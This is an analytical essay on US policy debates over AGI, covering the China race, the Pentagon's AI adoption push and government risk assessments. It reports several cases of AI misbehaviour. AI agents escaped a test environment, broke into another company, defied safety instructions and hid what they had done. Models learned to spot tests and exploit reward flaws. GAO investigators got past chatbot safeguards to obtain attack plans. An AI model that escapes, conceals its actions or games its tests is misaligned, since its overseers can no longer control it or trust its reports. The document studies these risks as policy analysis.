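Holding the lead looks harder still. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Gladstone, judged that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders cannot check that judgment, but much of the copying requires no spies. A company can put many questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models in ways like this. The commissioners noted in 2024 that Chinese companies had also been able to rent restricted Nvidia chips through cloud services, because export rules covered the chips themselves and not remote use of them.

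The House finding supports both sides. If China keeps up by copying, then stopping the copying would leave it further behind, and the American lead is more substantial than it looks. However, every American advance that goes on sale also gives China training material. A secret government project could refuse to sell access, but it would lose the revenue that now pays for much of the research. Hawks can also point out that imitation sometimes fails for decades. Girishankar noted, for example, that China still cannot produce a certified jet engine. A finished model is easier to steal, though, because it is a set of files, while building an engine depends on metallurgy and workshop skill that a thief can't take.

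The state probably can't add much by providing money. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* estimates that by August 2025 five American companies were spending the equivalent of a dozen Manhattan Projects a year on data centers. Helberg gave a more plausible example of state help in a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. He said that energy is a bottleneck for training large models and that the government could make it easier to get permits for data centers. The government could also help guard the laboratories. The DX rating would help less than it seems to, because it would move one project to the front of the queue for chips without producing more chips. The premise that the state can add something holds up best of the four, but only in a modest form, since easier permits and better security are far less than a Manhattan Project.

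### Whether racing makes everyone less safe

The day after the commission reported, the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that an AGI race was a "suicide race" (Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*). The fear is that competitors will skip safety work and build something that neither can control. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* that US-China racing could end in a takeover by misaligned AI. Others worry about war between the competitors. TIME described a war game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator responded by raising the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. (Those odds were the moderator's judgment, so the game illustrates the worry and doesn't measure it.)

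When Axios asked Kuiken about loss of control, he said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He acknowledged risks along the way and said people would have to confront them. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was more worried about complacency.

Kuiken's answer settles who should control AGI if anyone does, but Tegmark fears that no one will. If, for example, losing control would be twice as bad for Americans as a Chinese victory, and hurrying raises the chance of losing control by ten percentage points, then hurrying is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a Chinese victory by more than twenty points. For someone who thinks hurrying adds only one point, a cut of just over two points is enough. Much of the disagreement between hawks and their critics depends on these numbers, and neither USCC nor SCSP estimated them.

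Aschenbrenner gave a better reply, that a comfortable lead makes AGI safer because the leader can slow down at the dangerous moment without being overtaken. This is true if the lead is large enough and the leader is willing to give some of it up. A lead of only months over China would leave the United States little room to slow down, but if China is years behind and not racing, the United States already has time to be careful.

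In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, distinguished the contest with China, which he regarded as familiar great-power politics, from the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". Like the hawks, he wanted the United States to dominate the contest, but "without triggering disaster" in the race. That would mean competing hard over military and commercial AI while holding back from systems that nobody knows how to control. But the same companies, chips and models are used for both, so someone would have to decide where to stop and find a way to tell whether China had stopped too.

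## The view that AI is a tool to adopt now and AGI a distraction

Beall and the hawks disagree about how to handle AGI, but both put it at the center of policy. Many of the people who buy AI for the armed forces, or work with it there, care more about whether software can find a spare part, translate an intercepted call or plan a convoy, and how soon troops will have it. They think a country could build AGI first and still lose a war to one whose soldiers had learned to use simpler AI in the meantime.

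### The case for adoption first

People who hold this view usually compare AI to electricity. Most factory owners who bought electric motors in the 1890s used one big motor to replace the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building, so they gained little. The large gains came in the 1920s, after engineers had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Because anyone could buy a motor, the advantage went to the firms that rebuilt their factories.

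Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technology in the Biden Pentagon, made a similar argument about armed forces in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He called AI an enabler, like electricity or the combustion engine, rather than a weapon that one side can have first and analysts can count. An enabler has no military value until somebody connects it to a radar, a supply system or a planning staff, and it may transform one of these while doing little for another. Horowitz had argued earlier that a military's ability to exploit an innovation depends on its money and how readily it can reorganize. Britain's Royal Navy, for example, had aircraft carriers first, but the American and Japanese navies did more to learn how to fight with them.

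On this view, the gap between American and Chinese models looks small. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, cites estimates of three to seven months and calls the lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. If American laboratories are seven months ahead, but the US military needs three years to put a model to real use and China's needs two, China would field the capability five months before the United States. Cutting a year from the American military's delay would help as much as adding a year to the laboratories' lead, and the Pentagon has far more control over its own delay than over that lead.

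On this view, talk of AGI takes attention away from data, training and procurement. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI*, a short commentary published in July 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the term's absence from the White House's AI Action Plan. It argued that AGI has no clear definition and is irrelevant to the main questions about developing and using AI. It also argued that dramatic forecasts bring the laboratories users, data and revenue, while the country still lacks evidence-based plans for deployment. Its examples are jobs and schools, but the reasoning extends easily to defense.

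Senior Pentagon officials also emphasize using AI. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, thinks the department has historically deployed too little of it, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026). Andrew Mapes, then second in command of the Pentagon's AI office, told an intelligence conference in April that "people that use AI are going to replace those that don't" (AFCEA's *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security*).

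### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, made adoption its official policy in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9. It was one of three that day on AI, data and innovation, according to the law firm alert Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The unclassified text never mentions AGI. It does describe military AI as a race, but a race to integrate the technology, and it orders seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

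- **Swarm Forge:** elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- **Agent Network:** AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.
- **Ender's Foundry:** faster and better simulations of combat.
- **Open Arsenal:** technical intelligence becomes new weapons "in hours not years".
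- **Project Grant:** deterrence moves from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", which Hegseth does not explain.
- **GenAI.mil:** three million civilian and military staff get commercial AI models.
- **Enterprise Agents:** AI agents take on office work.

Each project has a single leader, who reports progress monthly, and each project had six months to show something to its future users. Hegseth also wanted new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. Whether an AI effort keeps its funding will depend largely on measures of use and "mission impact". Commanders who leave AI out of their exercises can expect a budget review.

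Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", so the sentence is poor evidence that the Pentagon weighed the risk of misaligned AI and accepted it. An AI researcher would read the word that way, but in government it could also mean agreement among offices. That meaning would fit the context, since the sentence comes in a passage about cycle times and adoption rates, just before one about bureaucratic obstacles. The Cipher Brief read it loosely, as a warning that moving too slowly is now riskier than "moving imperfectly".

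On either reading, he did not estimate the two risks, and the balance between them surely varies with the job. The memo applies the same rule to travel forms and the kill chain. If a chatbot garbles a travel form, someone can fill it in again, so waiting a year for a better chatbot would make little sense, but a mistake in the kill chain can kill the wrong people.

The document's only mention of "test and evaluation" is in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". The wording is slightly ambiguous, but testing seems to be one of the blockers rather than something being blocked, because the sentence also refers to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The Pentagon had earlier used the phrase "Responsible AI" for principles such as reliability and traceability, but here the passage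 on it is about keeping "ideological 'tuning'" out of models and preventing companies from restricting lawful military uses.

Congress left some limits in place. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for officers who run military programs, contrasts Hegseth's demand for speed with binding requirements in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which the board cannot waive. Hegseth's own demands also conflicted with each other. He wanted the best models and contracts that allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic, the first company to put frontier models on classified networks, refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

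### GenAI.mil

The most visible result so far is GenAI.mil, a website the department launched on December 9, 2025, with a government version of Google's Gemini (Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025)). In April, a Pentagon official said the site had more than 1.2 million users, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. In June, Michael put the total at 1.5 million and said the department had only 80,000 AI users in December, according to another DefenseScoop (2026) story. By the end of August, when the department announced that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok, the site had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million, according to Fortune (2026).

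The Department of War (2026) announced in June that over 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil and submitted "tens of millions" of prompts in its first six months. Few organizations of this size can have adopted new software so quickly, but the user count includes anyone who tried the site even once. The average is between about twelve and sixty prompts per person, which is light use, though a minority may well rely on the site every day.

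The announcement also cites "hundreds of thousands" of AI agents. Many are probably simple. Robert Malpass, who handles intelligence matters in the Pentagon's AI office, described its agent builder as a way to chain tasks such as summarizing and drafting documents, with little or no code. The Maven Smart System, which is used in targeting, matters more in wartime. Mapes said the department had expanded it within a year across its unclassified, secret and top-secret networks and to allies.

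### Errors by systems already in use

People who hold the adoption-first view also worry about safety. They fear that a system already in service will be wrong, that its users will believe it and act on the error, and that a rival will respond. This could happen without AGI or an AI that pursues its own aims.

Research on ordinary users gives some support to the worry about belief. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports Wharton research finding that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and go along with a model even when they know it is wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with people made them more confident without bringing them any closer to the truth. Intelligence analysts are trained to doubt sources, so they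 may do better than the people in these studies, though they may also have less time.

A case from the war with Iran shows how the three fears can combine. In spring 2026 the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo, according to Raw Story's retelling of the CNN story, *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

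Some parts of this account are better supported than others. According to the long extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four anonymous sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked into the report only just before the operation, found that AI had helped produce it, and called off the boarding. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with catching the mistake, but this seems to misread CNN's account, in which the analyst made it.

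CNN did not learn what the ship was actually carrying and could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The episode therefore can't be attributed to GenAI.mil or any particular model. The Pentagon and the special operations command declined to comment to CNN. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the AFP news agency (The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026)).

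The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source. A boarding would have been dangerous, but China might have responded only with a protest. In 1993 American officials wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks, and inspectors found nothing. The incident caused lasting anger in China but no fighting. Officials made that mistake without AI, but in 2026 the chatbot may have let one analyst quickly produce a finding and a professional-looking report without the colleagues who might have asked where the claim about the cargo came from.

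Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, used the case in The Intercept to argue that the technology industry and politicians were worrying about the wrong disaster. He argued that while they debated whether a rogue AI might kill everyone, a chatbot under direct human supervision had nearly led one nuclear power to attack another's ship. Biddle is right that supervision did not prevent the error. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, recalls that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. But people made every decision about the Chinese ship, and most of them apparently did not know they were relying on AI. Biddle goes too far in treating this danger as a reason to dismiss that of rogue AI, because a government can check its intelligence reports and also worry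 about models that break out of their test environments.

People can also blame AI for too much. After an American missile strike on an Iranian school killed more than 150 people, critics suspected the military's AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officials and people familiar with the bombing blamed human error. The Decoder describes a campaign in which AI helped pick thousands of targets while the military missed a note that one of them was a school. Both accounts could be true, if AI produced targets faster than people could check them. Shanahan said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades.

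### Against the models of late 2026

The weakest part of the view is now its dismissal of AGI as hypothetical. CNAS was right that the term is vague, but that is a reason to describe abilities precisely. Those abilities have arrived faster than the commentary implied. General-purpose models now do work in software, mathematics and science that would take an expert days or more. Officials who ignored forecasts of such systems in 2025 would have been planning for the wrong tools a year later. Hegseth implicitly concedes this with his 30-day rule, which would make little sense if the models were not changing quickly in ways that matter to soldiers.

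Electricity has also proved an imperfect comparison, because AI models can find ways around the controls placed on them. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another company. Biddle compares AI's behavior in such tests to a guided missile veering off course after launch, which keeps AI in the category of tools. That is fair, but militaries test where guided missiles go before issuing them. CNAS itself later published *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*, a commentary by Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan. The break-in also weakens the argument that a lead of a few months is meaningless. An army takes years to retrain its infantry, but using a model to attack computer networks may require only a data center and a small staff.

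There is little evidence that AGI distracted the Pentagon from adopting AI. Hegseth's memo orders the armed services to hand over catalogs of their data, which a directive had already required in May 2021. That directive came eighteen months before ChatGPT, so talk of AGI can hardly explain why the department still had to demand the catalogs in 2026.

The premise that institutions absorb AI slowly still has good support, despite the number of users. Giving 1.7 million people a chatbot doesn't by itself reorganize their work, just as replacing a factory's steam engine with one big electric motor didn't reorganize the factory. Hegseth seems to recognize this, since he asks commanders to redesign their work as if today's AI had existed when they first organized it. User counts don't measure whether any of them have. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief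 that most AI programs get stuck between the prototype and "trusted operational use" because they lack clean data, clear authority and links to older systems.

Performance in the field also remains doubtful. Most military AI needs a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut early in a war. The Army did not announce a project to build systems that work without one until March 2026. Estes also warned that models built for office work will perform poorly when an adversary feeds them false data.

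Better models will reduce some of these errors, but they could make overreliance worse. Suppose analysts write a thousand reports with a model that gets one in ten wrong. Because they know this, they catch 95 of the 100 errors, and five bad reports get through. If a better model gets one in a hundred wrong, but the analysts trust it so much that they catch only four of the ten errors, six bad reports get through.

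## The view that advanced AI is a catastrophic hazard

Some officials and advisers worry that advanced AI could work very well for someone who wants to kill a great many people, or could pursue an aim nobody gave it and that nobody can stop. These dangers worry them more than AI doing a routine job badly, as the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo did. They compare advanced AI to engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, and most of them want governments to regulate how companies build it as well as how armed forces use it.

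Misuse and loss of control are separate dangers. Misuse happens when someone uses an obedient system to do harm, whereas in a loss of control the harm comes from the system itself, even if everyone involved means well. A remedy for one can make the other worse. A model that always did what its user asked would be easy to control, but it would also be very useful to a terrorist.

Governments have commissioned several assessments of these dangers since 2022. Their conclusions differ greatly, sometimes even within the same year.

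### Gladstone's "Defense in Depth"

The most alarming assessment came from Gladstone AI, which the State Department commissioned in October 2022, for $250,000, to study the national security risks of advanced AI. GZERO Media's interview *Avoiding extinction* dates the commission to November and describes a four-person firm founded the year before to write such reports and brief officials. Work began a month before the release of ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, so the department was not simply reacting to the excitement over chatbots.

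*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on conversations with more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, safety organizations and the AI laboratories. Beall is the former Pentagon official who later contrasted the contest with China and the race to superintelligence. The three defined AGI as AI that can outperform people in every economically and strategically relevant domain, and noted that the leading laboratories all openly intended or expected to reach it by the end of the decade. They argued that competition was pushing the laboratories to prioritize spending on new abilities over safety and security.

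They thought this neglect would increase both dangers. A rival could steal a model from a poorly guarded American laboratory and use it as a weapon against the United States, or a laboratory could build a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". They called the risks "WMD-like and WMD-enabling", presumably because AI might do damage on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction or help someone build one, and they included human extinction among the possible outcomes. They also argued that the spread of the technology worsens both dangers, since each new developer is another possible attacker and another group that could lose control.

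Their plan has five "lines of effort":

1. **Interim safeguards**, for the next one to three years. The executive branch would set up an observatory to track advanced AI, impose temporary rules on developers and control exports along the AI supply chain.
2. **Preparedness.** Agencies would train staff, agree on warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans.
3. **Research.** The government would pay for technical safety work, including methods of alignment that could still work on AGI, and develop standards.
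4. **Law**, for four years out and beyond. Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to license AI development, along with civil and criminal liability and emergency powers.
5. **International rules.** An International AI Agency would monitor compliance, and the United States and its allies would jointly control the supply chain.

The licensing proposal attracted the most attention. TIME reported in March 2024 that Gladstone wanted Congress to outlaw training models with more than a certain amount of computing power. The new agency would set the limit, which might be just above what companies had used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Developers would need permission to train models above a second, lower threshold.

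Harris and colleagues reasoned about such limits in terms of "breakout" time, which in nuclear policy means how long a country would need to produce the material for a bomb. For AI, they meant how long someone starting from nothing would need to train a model as good as the current best. They gave an example set of rules under which training a GPT-4 equivalent would take 18 months on worst-case assumptions.

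A limit like this is hard to maintain. Suppose a regulator restricts chips so that an unlicensed group would need 18 months. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by slightly more than a factor of three each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, then a year later the group could finish in under six months with the same chips. The regulator would have to keep tightening the restriction or accept less and less warning. Gladstone did expect regulators to update their thresholds. But anyone can now download models better than GPT-4, and no catastrophe has followed from passing that level. A ceiling near it would have blocked most of the progress since, both useful and dangerous.

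The document's most striking numbers are also its weakest. In March 2024, CNN reported that Gladstone had asked some technical staff at the laboratories for their private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" that year. The answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Gladstone itself called them informal and probably biased. They came from people who had agreed to talk to a firm that studies catastrophe, and the phrase could cover anything from a permanent loss of trust in online video to mass death. The year passed without an AI catastrophe, but that doesn't refute even the highest estimate, which left an 80 percent chance of no such incident. If the same odds applied each year for five years, the chance of at least one would be between 18 and 67 percent. Few of the staff can have had mass death in mind at those odds, since they kept working at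 the laboratories.

The State Department did not endorse any of this. The title page says the contents "do not reflect the views" of the department or the US government, so the $250,000 commission shows only that someone at the department thought the question worth studying. Gregory Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ban on large training runs, and he was right. Congress has not created the proposed agency, and no federal law limits how much computing power a company may use to train a model.

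### RAND's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

Congress had meanwhile ordered a much broader assessment through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess dangers that could devastate or end civilization within 30 years. They turned to a federally funded research and development center that RAND runs for the department. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the unclassified literature on AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Their findings on three of these show how different AI looked from more familiar dangers.

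| | AI | Severe pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst consequences | Amplifies other catastrophes; destabilizes societies; possibly disempowers people | Mass death and illness; economic and social disruption | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones; possibly extinction |
| Likelihood | Deeply uncertain | Depends on human behavior and medical progress | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 percent |
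| Evidence | Little data and little rigorous modeling | Strong for natural outbreaks, thin for accidents and engineered germs | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |

For each hazard, Willis and colleagues traced how a disaster might unfold and where people could intervene. They did not rank the hazards by multiplying probability by damage, as risk analysts often do. They thought the evidence was too sparse and that a single number would hide the differences between, say, a volcano that erupts about every 15,000 years and a technology with no history of catastrophe.

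They described AI's risk as "deeply uncertain", a technical term for cases in which analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the causes work, what probabilities to assign or how to value the outcomes. They were not entirely consistent, since one of their tables lists the risk as increasing over the next decade, while they wrote in the summary that the uncertainty makes the size of any change hard to judge.

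They mainly argued that AI does no physical damage itself but is "like pouring gas on a fire". In a nuclear crisis, for example, a faulty AI system might give a leader a false warning of incoming enemy missiles. AI could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen or chemical, although that person would still have to make it. They thought none of this required superintelligence, but they also found "inadequate evidence" that AI's contribution would amount to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

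They were more dismissive of an AI takeover. They said its likelihood over a century was unknowable, found "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur in the next 30 years", and described such scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". Their footnote cites two works. One is about AI consciousness, which a system would not need in order to escape control. The other, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argues that apparent leaps in ability often come from how researchers measure them. That is relevant to how suddenly AI might improve, but it doesn't show how capable AI will be in 30 years.

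Elsewhere they warned readers not to mistake their low confidence in an estimate for a low probability. "No compelling evidence" therefore means that they could not support the takeover scenario, not that they found it unlikely.

The team suggested ways to recover from every hazard except AI. For AI it wrote "not applicable", because nobody could say how an AI catastrophe would happen. By contrast, it mentioned untested "stratospheric tents" as a way to limit the effects of a supervolcano. But if AI mostly amplifies wars, epidemics and blackouts, the plans for recovering from those should apply to AI as well.

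### The International AI Safety Report

After the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments also jointly commissioned a scientific assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers. The published list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States. The nominating governments did not control the text, which contains no policy recommendations.

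*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems "lack the capabilities" for this but are improving in relevant ways, such as working longer without help. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the project, is a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of deep learning.

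People who held this view thought the danger depended on what a system can do, what it tends to do and where people deploy it. A customer service chatbot can't do much harm even if its aims are bad, but a system that can rent its own computers, move money or run code in a power company could do much more.

AI systems can develop bad tendencies that no one intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that spot rather than to collect the coin. In another, training a model on people's ratings of its answers made it better at convincing them it was right without making it right more often. Bengio and colleagues found early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in how people reward them, so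 this problem may not go away as models improve.

They were less sure how to check whether a system has dangerous abilities. Models had increasingly learned to tell a test from real use and to find loopholes in tests, which could let such abilities go unnoticed. This weakens their reassurance, since testing is one of the main ways to find out that a system lacks an ability. Their evidence also predates December 2025.

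That September, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts brought together by the UN General Assembly, announced its first brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present outside the laboratory. It thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

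The panel defined loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report had, as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. People did stop the break-in, so there was a path back to control, and the February judgment about current systems is not strictly wrong. But it is much less comforting now, because the agents evidently had some of the abilities and tendencies that the Safety Report had listed as warning signs. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

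The two assessments are not fully independent, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. He has become an advocate as well. Two days after the panel's announcement, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called uncontrolled AI an unprecedented threat and said that agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human".

### The Accountability Office tries it

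In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. All four produced plans that the investigators judged feasible, each in under twelve hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November. The models' safeguards reacted every time, but the investigators got around them with well-known techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews.

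ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that the investigators tried each product only once. The result is still informative because all four attempts succeeded, which would happen only one time in sixteen if such attempts usually worked half the time. The companies told the GAO, ABC News' source, that they had improved their safeguards since the spring, so the result may not apply to the products people use now.

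GAO found that the information wasn't new, but that the products had compiled it in hours rather than weeks or months. Measuring how much danger this adds would require giving the same task to people with only a search engine and comparing the results. The attacks were also conventional. They would be terrible for their victims, but far less destructive than the global catastrophes that RAND and Gladstone had in mind.

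### What each method can establish

Gladstone was alarmed about advanced AI and RAND was mostly unpersuaded of the danger in the same year, and their methods explain much of the difference. Gladstone relied on interviews, which can reveal unpublished information, such as how badly a laboratory guards its models or what its staff say in private. But according to GZERO Media, the interviewers asked people what risks kept them up at night, a question that draws out only the risks people worry about. Two hundred such interviews can show that serious people are afraid, and perhaps why, but not how likely the danger is or how many of their colleagues share the fear.

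*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) uses a more disciplined way of asking experts. In RAND's Delphi study, 24 experts answered separately, saw a summary of the group's answers and then revised their own, a process meant to keep the loudest or most senior person from swaying everyone else. They considered which laws and policies would best reduce catastrophic risk. Their agreement would be worth knowing about, but they have never seen an AI catastrophe either, so even their revised opinions aren't based on experience of one.

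A literature review, such as RAND's or the Safety Report's, is better at separating what researchers have demonstrated from what they suspect. But it lags behind a field that changes every few months, and it can understate dangers that few people have studied. RAND's review covered only published, unclassified work, and in 2024 few researchers had tested whether AI agents would escape confinement.

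Testing gives the firmest evidence, but mainly of danger rather than safety. A workable attack plan proves that a model's safeguards can fail, but failure to produce one may only mean that the tester prompted the model poorly or that the model detected the test. Each test also measures one system on one task, so even a perfect test of today's models would not show what next year's will do. None of these methods yields a trustworthy probability of catastrophe.

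### Whether the assessments inflate the danger

Critics think this lack of a trustworthy probability rules out drastic regulation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made the argument in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a theory to work from, so their estimates, such as Gladstone's 4 to 20 percent, are personal feelings expressed as numbers.

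The critics also distrust the incentives of those giving the warnings. A firm that briefs governments on AI danger gets more work if governments are afraid, and a laboratory that calls its product as dangerous as a nuclear weapon is also advertising that product's power. Official sponsorship makes guesses look like findings. News stories about "a State Department report", for example, gave Gladstone's opinions an authority that the department had explicitly withheld. Some critics, including Biddle, add that these warnings distract politicians from the harm AI is already doing.

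These objections count heavily against Gladstone's numbers and somewhat less against its argument. Motives can't settle whether laboratories guard their models badly, which someone could go and check. The Safety Report is also harder to dismiss as the work of alarmists, since Kapoor was one of its writers and Narayanan one of its senior advisers. (Its disclaimer notes that individual contributors may not agree with all of it.)

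People who see AI as a hazard reply that a government is judging the risk even if it declines to put a number on it. If it leaves companies free to train whatever they like, it is acting as though the danger were small, and it has no better evidence for that than Gladstone had for the 20 percent figure. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because officials may lock in useless rules if they act early but may not get proof of the danger until it causes a disaster.

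They can also point out that some of what critics called speculation in 2024 has since happened. RAND's team classed loss of control as a thought exercise, and two years later a UN panel was examining a real case of agents defying instructions. But there has been no comparable case of an AI going from breaking into a company to endangering a civilization. RAND's team asked what a highly capable AI would have to do to cause a global catastrophe. Neither Gladstone's executive summary nor the UN panel's announcement answers that in any detail.

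How much this matters depends on what a government wants to do. Aviation regulators require airlines to report near misses without first estimating how likely each one was to lead to a crash. The UN panel suggests adapting incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards from such industries. These measures would be worth their modest cost even if the worst fears turn out to be wrong. A ban on training larger models would prevent a great deal of medical and scientific progress and economic growth, so its supporters need much better evidence than anyone has yet produced.

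## The view that governments should prepare for several futures

Some analysts, many of them at RAND, think AGI is plausible enough that governments should have plans for it. They decline to forecast when it will arrive or whether it will be beneficial or disastrous. They want governments to prepare without settling those questions, just as a regulator can require incident reports without knowing whether a catastrophe is coming.

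RAND began a research program on the subject in December 2023. Two of its leaders, Mitre and Predd, call AI that can replace or outdo people "a technically credible possibility" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. They think anyone who plans on the opposite assumption risks being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". Similarly, the main finding of a Canadian workshop, reported in *AI National Security Scenarios*, was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

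The argument for preparing is that planning for AGI that never comes wastes some staff time, whereas failing to plan for AGI that does come forces officials to improvise in a crisis. This favors planning only while the plans take few resources. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) recall how the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset a president's agenda, although officials could have foreseen many of the underlying trends. These examples are selective, since people forget the trends that worried officials and came to nothing.

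### Five problems and a million programmers

In March 2025 Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon strategist who runs RAND's division for global risks, made this argument to a Senate subcommittee. In his written testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he asks what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. If the world has about 30 million professional programmers, the top 1 percent is 300,000 people, less than a third of the number the company would have.

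Mitre used the case to introduce five problems that he and Joel Predd had published the month before. One is a sudden war-winning weapon. A million programmers could search an enemy's networks for flaws until the programmers' owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the enemy unable to strike back in kind.

A broad shift in power would come more slowly, as AGI changed what makes a military strong. It might, for example, favor forces that hide over forces that search, or masses of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. Mitre cited Horowitz's research for the claim that adopting a technology usually matters more than inventing it, so the adoption-first view appears here as one of five problems. On this reasoning, a country that used rented programmers throughout its armed forces could gain more than the country that built them. Mitre and Horowitz later edited *The Artificial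 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

AGI might also act as a "malicious mentor" to people without expertise, guiding them through making a dangerous weapon. Like RAND's 2024 team, Mitre conceded that there is a gap between knowing how to build such a weapon and building it, but he thought AI agents might help narrow it. For malware there is hardly any gap, because a criminal who can't write code could have AI write it.

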